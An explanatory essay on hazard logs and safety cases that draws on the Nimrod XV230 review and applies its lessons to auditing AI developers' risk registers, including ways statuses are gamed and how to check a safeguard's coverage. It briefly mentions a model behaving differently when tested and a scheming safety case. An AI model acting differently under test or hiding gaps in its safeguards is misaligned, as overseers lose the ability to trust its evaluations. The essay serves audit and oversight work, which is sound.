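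The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the loss of RAF Nimrod XV230 in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). According to his summary, which appears in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the manufacturer, BAE Systems, did the first two phases of the work and left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". These groups overlap, so the percentages can't be added together. Hazard H73, the fire risk from the hot pipe, was in both.

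According to the review, BAE Systems gave the impression at handover meetings in 2004 that it had completed the task, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left unfinished. The Ministry of Defence's project team didn't read the reports carefully. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without reading any of them. The project team then rated H73 "Tolerable", on grounds that the review calls "manifestly inadequate".

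H73 was correctly marked "Open", and anyone who had read the log could have seen that. Stating the number of open hazards on the first page would have made it much harder to approve the handover without scrutiny. Changing the status to "Tolerable" did more damage, because it replaced an accurate status with one that had no good evidence to support it.

Some of the evidence in the Nimrod safety case was false. *MASSC Issue 3*, a British military manual on safety cases for aircraft, explains that the case relied on fire detection and suppression in the part of the aircraft where the fire broke out, but that part had neither. The case also assumed that the hot pipe was used only while the engines started, although crews routinely used it throughout the flight. An engineer could have disproved the first claim by looking inside the aircraft, and a crew member could have corrected the second.

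In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) said that none of the people who operated the Nimrod had helped to write its safety case, and very few knew it existed. Everyone involved assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown for 30 years.

### How people game statuses, and how statuses drift

The Nimrod log at least showed the unfinished work, but a team under pressure can make a log look better than it is without writing anything false.

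The simplest way is to count closed entries. Fennel has one resolved hazard out of four, or 25%. If the team split H1 into five entries, one for each kind of biological agent, the count would be five out of eight, or 63%. If it also merged H3 into H2, since fraud is a kind of harmful request, the figure would rise to five out of seven, or 71%. The model would be no safer, and the classifier in H2 would hide the missing safeguard in H3.

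Splitting an entry can make sense, for example when different safeguards apply to different parts of it, but each new entry then needs its own evidence. If the 300 questions in July's test covered five kinds of agent equally, each new entry would have only 60 of them. With no usable answers, the upper bound for each would be 4.9%, well above Fennel's threshold of 2%. Adding March's test would lower it only to about 2.5%. All five entries should therefore read "not ruled out", and splitting H1 would reduce the number of resolved hazards to zero.

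When a team merges two entries, the new entry should take the worse of the two statuses, and both old entries should stay in the log with a link to the new one. Projects don't always keep old entries. MOD (2014), a document released by the British Ministry of Defence, shows that staff deleted an accident sequence, A15, from the hazard log of the Tornado combat aircraft after concluding that it wasn't valid in its own right. That conclusion may have been reasonable, and the explanation survived in other papers, but someone comparing two versions of the log would have seen only that the entry was missing.

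Lists of defeaters can mislead in a similar way. A team can list 20 minor doubts, answer them all and report that none remain open. A reader should look for the doubts that would defeat the top claim, such as whether the model behaves differently in tests, and be suspicious if they are missing. Outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's scheming case listed ten defeaters that the company hadn't noted.

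Statuses also become misleading without anyone intending it, for example when people report that a risk was "ruled out" but omit the limits of that finding. Haddon-Cave passes on a warning from the safety researcher Tim Kelly about safety cases whose writers claim that all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated and refer the reader to the hazard log, where the record is less tidy. Caveats can lose their effect in the same way. Thezvi complains that Anthropic concedes versions of his objections at several points in the August report without changing its conclusions.

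Developers can correct drift if they catch it early. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic clarified that some passages covered only risks from failures similar to those it had already found in that model, not all future alignment risks. A reader of the first version could easily have read those passages more broadly.

### How to audit a register

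Haddon-Cave complains that audits of safety cases tend to look at process rather than substance. He quotes a railway inspector who told an earlier inquiry that auditors "chase paper trails" when they should check what is actually going on. An auditor who confirmed that every field in the Nimrod log was filled in would have learned little about the aircraft.

A more useful audit of an AI developer's register would go like this:

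1. **Compare versions.** Collect the current register and as many older versions as possible, and look for entries that vanished, merged or changed their wording. Ask for the reason for each.
2. **Sample the closed entries.** Check every closed entry that could involve deaths, and a random sample of the rest.
3. **Trace each one to its evidence.** Open the test itself, and check the model version, the date, the number of attempts and how many of them the model refused.
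4. **Test the coverage claim.** List the routes to the model without the safety team's help, and send a harmless blocked phrase through each.
5. **Talk to the people who run the safeguards.** Ask what has stopped working, and what they would expect to go wrong next.

The sample has to be large enough to catch wrongly closed entries. Suppose a register has 100 closed entries and the team closed ten of them wrongly. An auditor who checks ten entries at random has a 67% chance of finding at least one error, and one who checks 25 has a 95% chance. The auditor should choose the sample, because a team that picks its own will offer its best work.

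The list of routes for the coverage test should come from someone who has no reason to think about safeguards. Fennel's price list would have shown the batch service on the day it launched, two weeks before an engineer noticed that the service lacked the classifier.

The British manual suggests questions for reviewers that also work well for AI. Reviewers can ask which safeguards the team considers weak, who owns them, and why the risk is tolerable anyway. A team that can't name any weak safeguards probably hasn't looked very hard. Reviewers can also ask whether reports from daily use support or contradict the safeguards' claimed effectiveness, and what the team did about the last independent review.

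Someone with only the published documents can compare versions and check whether each status has a scope, a date and a named source of evidence. Testing coverage is harder, but if the developer publishes a harmless phrase that is blocked, a customer can try it on the routes available to her. Tracing the evidence requires access. If the developer refuses access, the auditor should record "not checked" instead of assuming the status is correct.

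### Legal duties

The law may also require a developer to publish some of this or let somebody audit it. The rules to check include the EU's rules on model reports, California's SB 53 on transparency reports and Illinois's SB 315 on audits. A company's voluntary report may not satisfy them. Anthropic says in its February report that it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, not as any law defines it, so "very low" in that report is not a rating of the risk that California's law defines.

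Before relying on a legally required report, a developer or reader should look up the following in the current text of the law:

- which risks it covers, and how it defines them;
- whether the developer has to publish a conclusion about each risk, or only describe how it assesses them;
- whether the developer must mark and justify redactions, and who may see the full text;
- whether an auditor has to examine the evidence, or only whether the company followed its own procedures.

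The last of these affects a status the most. If Fennel's procedure requires a yearly test of the classifier, an auditor of procedures can confirm that the test took place, and could pass the company even if the classifier had blocked nothing.
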